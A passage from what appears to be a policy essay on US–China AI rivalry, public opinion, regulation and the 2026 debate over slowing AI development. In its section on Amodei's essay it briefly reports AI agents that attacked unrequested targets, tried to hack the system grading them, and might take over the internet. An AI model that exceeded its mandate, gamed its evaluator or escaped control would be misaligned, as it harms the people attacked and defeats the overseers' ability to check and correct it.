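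Other parts of the survey are more encouraging. Across the seven countries, the preference for international rules was strongest for military AI, where an agreement between rivals would matter most. People who generally favored international cooperation, even if it meant giving up some national sovereignty, also favored it for AI. This suggests that many people apply their general opinion of international cooperation to AI rather than forming a separate one. If so, a vivid account of AI's dangers might raise support for safety rules without changing support for a treaty.

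American voters can want both oversight of AI and rivalry with China. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware, which are meant to hold China back. This was the widest gap between the parties in the poll. The large majority the institute found for safety standards therefore includes many people who also want to keep AI technology away from China, the country Washington would have to negotiate with.

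Zhang and Dafoe's question about cooperation is still the most direct, since it named China and mentioned giving up some advantages. About half of Americans favored cooperation, and only about one in six opposed it. On average, though, respondents saw only a 48% chance that the two countries could cooperate to make AI safe and aligned with human values, and a 40% chance that they could cooperate to stop AI surveillance from violating privacy. But they answered in 2018, before ChatGPT and before US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China.

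The American public would probably neither firmly oppose an agreement with China nor demand one. A president would therefore have room to negotiate, but opponents could also say that the president was giving away the lead. In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, 46% of people who read a nationalist article making roughly that case agreed with cooperation, against 49% of the control group. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the participants read only a few sentences once, while a real campaign against a treaty would last for months.

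## What governments have done with the message

Almost every national AI strategy mentions both risks and benefits, so what officials want is easier to judge from which claims they back with money, deadlines or penalties. Until recently, governments mostly spent money on pursuing AI's benefits and competing with rivals, and responded to the danger by asking companies for information.

### China's plans

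China's State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and a new engine of economic growth in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017. The plan also warned that AI could disrupt employment and invade privacy (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

China's State Council set numerical targets in its AI plan for the prize but not for safety. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, singled out the goal of making China the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The council also wanted the core AI industry to be worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion at the time, by that year. For safety, it promised laws, ethical norms and security assessments. DataGovHub's *China AI Strategy*, which summarizes the plan's four principles, lists regulation for security and ethics under the principle that the market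 should lead.

The council's "AI+" initiative of August 2025 is more about using AI than about developing it before anyone else. The council hopes for "a revolutionary leap in productive forces", according to the translation in Sinocism's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that the initiative aims for more than 70% adoption of applications such as AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes the emphasis on open-source AI, which could also benefit other countries. The initiative also addresses the danger, with calls for AI legislation, better security assessments and a tiered approach to governance, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*.

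According to Transformer, the AI+ document never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which Beijing released in March 2026, mentions general AI only to say that China will "explore development paths" for it. A government could pursue superintelligence without announcing it, but a serious state project would need an enormous amount of centrally directed computing power, and Transformer found no concerted attempt to arrange that.

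China has also regulated AI, most firmly against political dangers. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to file their algorithms, undergo security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Regulators first proposed licensing every service in advance, but dropped the idea. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping warned the Politburo that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", and in the same session urged officials to master advanced chips.

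### Washington's strategies

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as its chair. The commission's final report, published in March 2021, called AI technologies "the most powerful tools in generations" for expanding knowledge and prosperity. Its most urgent passages were about rivalry, and it warned that "China's plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans". The report discussed danger largely in terms of what adversaries might do with AI, which made the danger another reason to hurry. The commission recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

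The Biden administration acted on the rivalry claim in October 2022, when it restricted China's access to advanced chips. A few weeks earlier, national security adviser Jake Sullivan had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Many earlier U.S. restrictions had targeted particular companies. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats the new rules as a decisive shift because they targeted the computing power behind the most advanced AI.

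Fear of catastrophe probably contributed to these controls too. Transformer, citing *Wired*, traces them to a small group of officials with ties to CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Fear of uncontrolled AI and fear of Chinese power could each justify keeping chips from China, so the officials didn't have to settle which worried them more.

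President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is a clear official example of dual framing. It began by saying that AI "holds extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". Among other things, it required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ calculations to tell the government about their safety tests, but it didn't give officials a general power to stop a company from releasing a model that did badly on them.

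President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That July he published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. It opens with a call for "global dominance" and promises "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once". The danger claim still appears toward the end, in a passage on cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The plan also recommends research on controlling AI systems and government testing of the most advanced models. But it starts with removing regulations, and Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues that this mostly benefits the large technology companies that Trump courted during his campaign.

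The chip controls have lasted longer than Biden's safety order, but sales have weakened them. Lawfare reports that Trump began his second term with new controls, then reversed course after months of pressure from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang accompanied Trump to Beijing in May 2026. A government can therefore announce a race for dominance and still let a company sell chips to its rival, if the company is important enough.

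### From safety to security

Britain opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Technology secretary Peter Kyle presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy".

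The new name made the danger sound more like an attack by enemies and less like an accident by a developer. The institute's work changed less, and its researchers still test models for dangerous abilities and study loss of control. A government that wants AI companies to invest may find it easier to continue this work if it is called security.

The United States followed in June 2025, renaming its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that innovators would no longer be limited by regulations imposed "under the guise of national security". CAISI kept testing models for national security risks.

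Britain had less reason than America to talk about a race. Aspen Digital's *Strategic Reorientation on AI Competition with China* (2025) records a British discussion in February 2025 whose participants concluded that the country "cannot outcompete China" in technologies like AI. They advised against describing the relationship with China as an arms race and suggested looking for a "common cause" on AI safety.

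### How companies used the race

In an April 2026 study, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim traced how American technology companies used the idea of a race with China to seek export controls, government contracts and lighter regulation. A companion article in Transformer, by one of the four, quotes Samm Sacks on Washington's "open secret": "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

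Contracts are the simplest case. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after Trump's inauguration, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement saying "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir, whose chief executive made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The companies' arguments may have contributed, but the Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI, so we can't tell from the timing how much.

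Companies used the AI race to argue for opposite policies on export controls. Anthropic wanted tighter controls so that China wouldn't build powerful AI first. Nvidia wanted looser ones, arguing that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks agreed with Nvidia and defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. The race argument can make both selling chips and refusing to sell them sound patriotic, so it doesn't guide policy much.

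The argument for deregulation is older. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that if they restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, America would fall behind Chinese competitors. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that senators and executives shared an "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building AI. A senator who believes this will see limits on those companies as holding back the country.

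OpenAI's requests to the US government changed considerably between 2023 and 2025. In May 2023, Sam Altman told the Senate that he favored a federal agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later, he asked senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the need to beat it as a reason to build more data centers and loosen copyright rules on training data.

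In Senate testimony in July 2023, Dario Amodei warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years, but argued that an American pause would hand AI's power to adversaries. A senator who believed him would have reason both to pass safety rules and to reject any that caused much delay.

### The fight over SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

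OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to write to their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

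Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but the China argument may not have been the reason. His veto message doesn't mention China. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security", and he agreed with its sponsor that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He may have had other reasons, such as the importance of AI companies to California's economy. The legislature had heard the China argument and still passed the bill.

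The same argument suffered a bigger defeat in Congress. In May 2025 the House voted to block state regulation of AI for ten years. Supporters said the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate removed the provision in July, 99 to 1. Even so, companies and investors kept funding the argument. A political fund started by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to back pro-AI candidates and oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

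### Does deregulation help win a race?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing, and asks whether dropping safety rules would help them. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he calls the belief that it would the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it depends on three assumptions:

1. A country that moves faster gets a lead that lasts.
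2. Safety rules slow development substantially.
3. The lead is worth more to national security than the protection the country gave up.

Abiri responds to the first argument by pointing out that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If safety testing delays an American model by a month and China can match that model within six months, skipping the tests gives the United States one more month in the lead, after which both countries have an untested technology. In response to the second, he reports that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and he cites research on environmental regulation, which often found small effects on competitiveness and sometimes more innovation.

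Abiri tests the third assumption over three periods. He thinks deregulation makes cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation easier in the near term. In the medium term, it removes safeguards against biological weapons, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA. In the long term, it leaves developers racing toward AGI they can't control. If every major country reasons the same way, each ends up exposed to the others' unsafe systems as well as its own.

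His first point is the weakest. The 2% gap dates from early 2025, and companies with a small gap in test results can still have a large gap in what they can afford to build. A lead might also last much longer if AI were improving AI, though skipping safety work would then be especially dangerous.

The comparison with environmental rules doesn't settle the second assumption either. Abiri's evidence is good enough to defend rules that burden companies little, such as a requirement to publish a safety plan. But a cap on how quickly a company's models improve is meant to cause delay, so its defenders have to argue that the delay is worth it.

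### How real is the competition?

One reply to these critics is that companies didn't invent China's ambitions. Beijing publicly announced its 2030 goal, and in 2018 Xi told officials to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, the policy scholar Bill Drexel (2026) thinks officials are right to worry about military and economic advantage, because advanced AI will affect everything from weapons to medicine.

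Chinese companies are also strong competitors. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with chips Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, briefly led an independent ranking of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some buyers in China will break American law to get better chips. AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* describes a House hearing where the committee's chairman cited a $2.5 billion smuggling case and said it was essential for America to keep "a decisive lead".

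But most of this evidence shows that China wants to be rich, powerful and self-sufficient in AI, which is different from racing to superintelligence. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the same House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency and on using AI in the physical world, both because they are short of computing power and because of Beijing's priorities. If the shortage is the main reason, Chinese restraint could end once developers get more chips.

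China has a severe shortage of AI chips. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate that American production in 2026 will equal about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, while Huawei's will equal 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1% to 2% as much. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which is unlikely to understate China's strength, found that China couldn't have a competitive AI industry without foreign equipment, restricted chips and capabilities taken from American models.

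These figures support export controls better than they support deregulation. If America leads because it has far more chips, a requirement to test models is unlikely to end that lead. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition and its risks are real, but warns that a strategy based on an incomplete picture of the competition could produce something worse than the threat it was meant to stop.

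### How common is race language?

CSET tried twice to count how often the message appears. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources for four ways of presenting AI. "Competition" describes AI as a race or battle, and "economic gold rush" is close to the prize claim. "Killer robots" is mainly about autonomous weapons, but its search terms included "existential risk", so it comes closest to counting the danger claim.

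| Way of presenting AI | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four, but more than 95% of the articles used none of them. Its share peaked in 2015, two years before China published its plan, and then fell and leveled off. The count also includes business rivalry. The largest source was PR Newswire, a press release distributor, with 380 of the 1,702 uses. These are news articles from before ChatGPT, not official documents, so they can't show how often officials talked about a race when they made the policies described above.

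In its earlier, smaller count of about 4,000 articles from Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*, CSET also recorded why people used race language. Most used it to explain the state of the world. The Americans who used it to argue for a change came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Similarly, Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, found that industry speakers in a 300,000-word sample from the EU, Britain and the United States very consistently described AI as a race, while advocates and academics had no common way of talking about it.

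### Which messages legislators respond to

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on real legislators, which is rare in this field. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices in late 2021, assigning the emails at random. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information, and those sent to a control group gave only background on the think tank. The stories and the information emphasized either technological competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him.

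Schiff and Schiff then measured whether anyone in the office clicked a link, registered for a webinar on AI, or attended it. Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 control offices had responded, about 13 in 100 would have responded to a story. The competition and ethics messages did equally well, and Schiff and Schiff report that the result didn't depend on party.

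An email about China did no better than one about a wrongful arrest, which doesn't fit the idea that mentioning China gets legislators to act. But clicking a link is very different from voting for a bill, and state legislators have less to do with foreign policy than members of Congress. Schiff and Schiff also didn't test a message about catastrophe, the strongest form of the danger claim, so their experiment doesn't show how legislators would have responded to one.

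A survey of local US officials shows opinion moving toward AI regulation during a period full of warnings. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in May and June 2023.

| Local officials who agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
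|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Over the same period, the share of officials expecting AI's overall impact by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. The second survey came soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, but also after millions of people had tried ChatGPT, and Hatz and colleagues can't separate the effects of the two. The officials' specific worries were mostly about more familiar harms than extinction. In the two surveys combined, 83% expected more surveillance and 69% more misinformation.

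Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations of AI's effects but disagreed about policy. A warning that changes what officials expect may therefore leave much of their disagreement about regulation unresolved, as seems to happen with voters. More than half of the officials also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which gives anyone with a clear story a chance to influence them.

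### Warnings that became law

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53. The legislature wrote in it that AI could bring advances in medicine and wildfire prevention but could also pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Large developers must publish their plans for managing such risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

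New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Both laws show that officials will act on a warning about catastrophe even while their national government talks about winning a race. But the laws mostly make companies disclose what they are doing, and neither requires state approval before a model is released.

Most state AI laws do not address catastrophic risk. Hatz and colleagues report that state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023 and enacted 14, on subjects such as police use of AI and faked political advertisements. The Trump administration has tried to discourage state rules, and the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) complained in June that Washington had resisted the states' efforts while leaving regulation to Congress.

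Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was little consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. But on the same day, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on an AI bill.

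The proposals then became much stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three bills under consideration in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although companies had been asking Congress to do so in the name of beating China.

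| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it would do or does |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Not law; the governor vetoed it in 2024 | Safety plans, audits and liability |
| SB 53 (California) | Law, in force since January 2026 | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Law, due to take effect in January 2027 | Published safety plans and incident reports |
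| FRONTIER Act (Congress) | Proposal | Independent evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Congress) | Proposal | Federal approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (Congress) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards and liability |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing. It would let CAISI, the center whose name dropped the word "safety" in 2025, limit how fast a developer's models gain capability and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The limits would apply to companies in the United States whether or not China adopted its own, so the bill conflicts with the usual argument about the race with China more directly than SB 1047 did.

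In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems". Don Beyer, another sponsor, cites recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts" as reasons to act, and hopes for an age of responsible innovation.

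The incidents probably explain the timing, since experts had been giving similar warnings for years without getting a bill this strong. But the warnings had already produced much of the bill's content. Safety plans, incident reports and outside audits were in SB 1047, two years before an AI model broke into Hugging Face. People who feared a catastrophe therefore had proposals ready when members of Congress suddenly wanted to act.

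The Trump administration came to office dismissing safety rules as a burden, but during 2026 it began reviewing AI models before their release. According to the Internet Governance Project, an executive order provided for classified tests of AI models, and critics objected that the process had no written standards or right of appeal. No law specified what a model had to pass. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration was already doing.

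The proposals in Congress have little time left before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, after which sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bill. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. If it passed, the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

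## Whether rivals reach agreements while both want the prize

Congress can order American companies to slow down, but it has no authority over Chinese ones, so limiting both would require an agreement. Governments and companies have made many agreements about AI since 2023, nearly all while the signatories were also trying to win the prize.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories wrote that AI offered "enormous global opportunities" and that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they did not describe countries as rivals for the prize. The United States and China both signed, a year after the United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips.

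Three more summits followed:

| Summit | Who signed the main declaration | Emphasis | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Catastrophic risk alongside opportunity | To study the risks together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | To link national AI safety institutes |
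| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | Access, jobs and the environment | To make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Growth and wide access | To share AI tools and expertise voluntarily |

None of these declarations is binding, and none limits how fast anyone develops AI. The summits also focused less on danger over time. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, though Britain did so partly because it thought the statement contained too little about national security. In New Delhi, the United States signed the declaration even though the White House technology adviser,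 Michael Kratsios, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

Rivals seem willing to sign almost any description of AI as long as it doesn't oblige them to do much. The United States and China both signed the most alarming of the four texts and one of the most cheerful, so the signatures don't show that talk of danger drives rivals apart or that talk of benefits brings them together. The only text the United States didn't sign was the one in Paris, three weeks after President Trump took office.

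Companies went further than governments in Seoul. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. So rivals from the United States and China agreed to stop under some conditions. About a dozen companies had published safety frameworks by early 2025. But each company chooses its own threshold and decides for itself whether it has crossed it, so one that never finds its own risks intolerable can keep its promise without slowing down.

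### A week in September 2026

Executives at the leading companies asked for something much more demanding in 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) dates the change to early June, when Anthropic called for developers to slow or suspend their work. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Late that month, Sam Altman said developers might need to slow down voluntarily so society could catch up. At about the same time, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

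On September 8, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had moved there from OpenAI only a few months earlier because he thought Anthropic was more cautious. He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*, his warning drew 142 million views on X in about 36 hours. The head of Anthropic's alignment science team, who was staying at the company, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance of this in the next decade above 10%.

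Senator Ted Cruz, one of Washington's loudest advocates for beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were necessary. So at least one politician who believes strongly in the rivalry with China could also take the dangers of AI seriously.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed slowing the whole industry down. Amodei began with the prize, writing that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and that his own father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He then turned to the dangers and gave two reasons for acting now.

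One was that AI had been improving drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei described a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system grading them. He conceded that the attack had hurt no one and done little economic damage. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

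He proposed three steps, which companies and governments wouldn't have to take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, the kind of access that its own employees have. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately and alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
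3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify that everyone was complying.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about how a dangerous one might behave. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study why. He thought even an extra year or two of this work, before models reached critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk. That is a reasonable answer to people who ask what a slowdown would be for, though nobody can be sure that alignment research would reduce the risk that much so quickly.

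The same essay contained the rivalry claim. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the US government to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, to act against smugglers, and to limit China's use of data centers in other countries.

Denying China chips makes Amodei's second step easier and his third step harder. A larger lead leaves more time to slow down, as Aschenbrenner had argued. But Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States’ lead in AI", so China would be joining an agreement that preserved its own disadvantage.

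In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Amodei had not explained which abilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long. Bauschard also asked why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy supplies and alliances.

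### Replies from rivals, Trump and Beijing

At the New Delhi summit in February, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had the executives on stage join hands and raise them, but Altman and Amodei, who were standing next to each other, didn't hold hands. In September they at least wanted the same policy, a coordinated slowdown. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all said they supported one on the day Amodei published his essay, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026).

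Four rivals that all expected enormous profits from AI said publicly that they would rather go slower together. This doesn't fit the theory that a big enough prize makes every developer want to race. But none of the four announced that it was slowing down, and a promise to slow down if everyone else does requires very little of a company until the others act.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. A slowdown that keeps every company in its present position benefits the leader most.

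Trump rejected the idea the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins". ChinaTechNews' *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) reported that he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no details, and said that winning would itself help to deal with the risks.

Trump was less restrained on his social network, Truth Social. According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026), he named Amodei, complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and argued that China would benefit most from a slowdown.

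Trump had accepted that advanced AI was a prize and that rivals were competing for it, but he had rejected most of the claim that it was dangerous. A bargain to avoid a shared catastrophe can't appeal to a leader who thinks the catastrophe won't happen.

Beijing objected to the essay for different reasons. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan noted that the ministry had treated an executive's personal blog post as though it were White House policy. The president was in fact attacking the post. But the ministry's claim of rivalry had a basis. Anthropic had written in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

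The state newspaper *Global Times* also interviewed Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Karpf had made a similar point about Anthropic's position in the United States.

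Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as a technology that will settle national security and the future of civilization, an AI company is no longer an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure". If he's right, the double message would have given Beijing reason to treat Anthropic as an arm of American power even if Amodei's essay had never made the request about chips or mentioned China.

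China's foreign ministry also pushed back on American companies' calls for a slowdown and warned against "fear-mongering", Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*. A country that is behind has reason to reject a slowdown even if nobody insults it.

### The antitrust suit

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, on September 18. The subscribers called the executives' public support for slowing down AI an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

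American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and an agreement to release better models more slowly would look much like such a restriction. The subscribers first have to show that there was an agreement. Four executives can support the same policy without having agreed on anything, and it would be unusual to conspire by announcing their views in public.

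Antitrust law might prohibit an agreement between AI companies even if they made it for safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a group of competitors can't defend such a rule by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

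Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay. He wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They may both have been right, because companies usually face much less legal risk when they exchange information about accidents or hire outside evaluators than when they agree to limit the pace of development.

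The suit makes executives' calls for restraint slightly more believable, because their companies may now have to defend those calls in court. But it also gives company lawyers a reason to stop executives from making more of them.

### The US–China incident channel

On September 16, two days after the commerce ministry's reply, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Curi and Caputo that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. He met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York that weekend for talks that also covered trade and rare earths. Afterward Bessent said he had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. "We want a shared vision of common goals and common threats," he told reporters, according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi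 talks*.

President Xi Jinping then made a three-day state visit to Washington. On September 25 the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue, with the next meeting by November. The governments released nearly identical sentences about the dialogue, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), saying its purpose was to exchange views on "risks and benefits". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported a White House statement that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government went on calling it AI.

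The channel lets each government warn the other about an incident, but it doesn't limit what either country may build. Berkowitz noted that it wasn't clear which incidents were serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither government announced a penalty for staying silent, so a country could keep quiet about an accident out of embarrassment or to hide how advanced its models were.

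Even so, an incident channel can be useful between countries that don't trust each other. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese banks, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed to set up that hotline in June 1963. It didn't limit any weapons, but within two months they had also signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

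Trump showed no interest in a comparable next step. His administration had "flatly rejected" calls to pace AI, according to Curi and Caputo, and he had said that slowing down would help China catch up. At the summit, the leaders agreed to meet again in November at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and China expected the AI dialogue to take place that month. But neither government had promised to use these meetings to negotiate a limit. Amodei praised the channel in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), but still wanted Washington to hold "the line on export controls".

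### The White House accord

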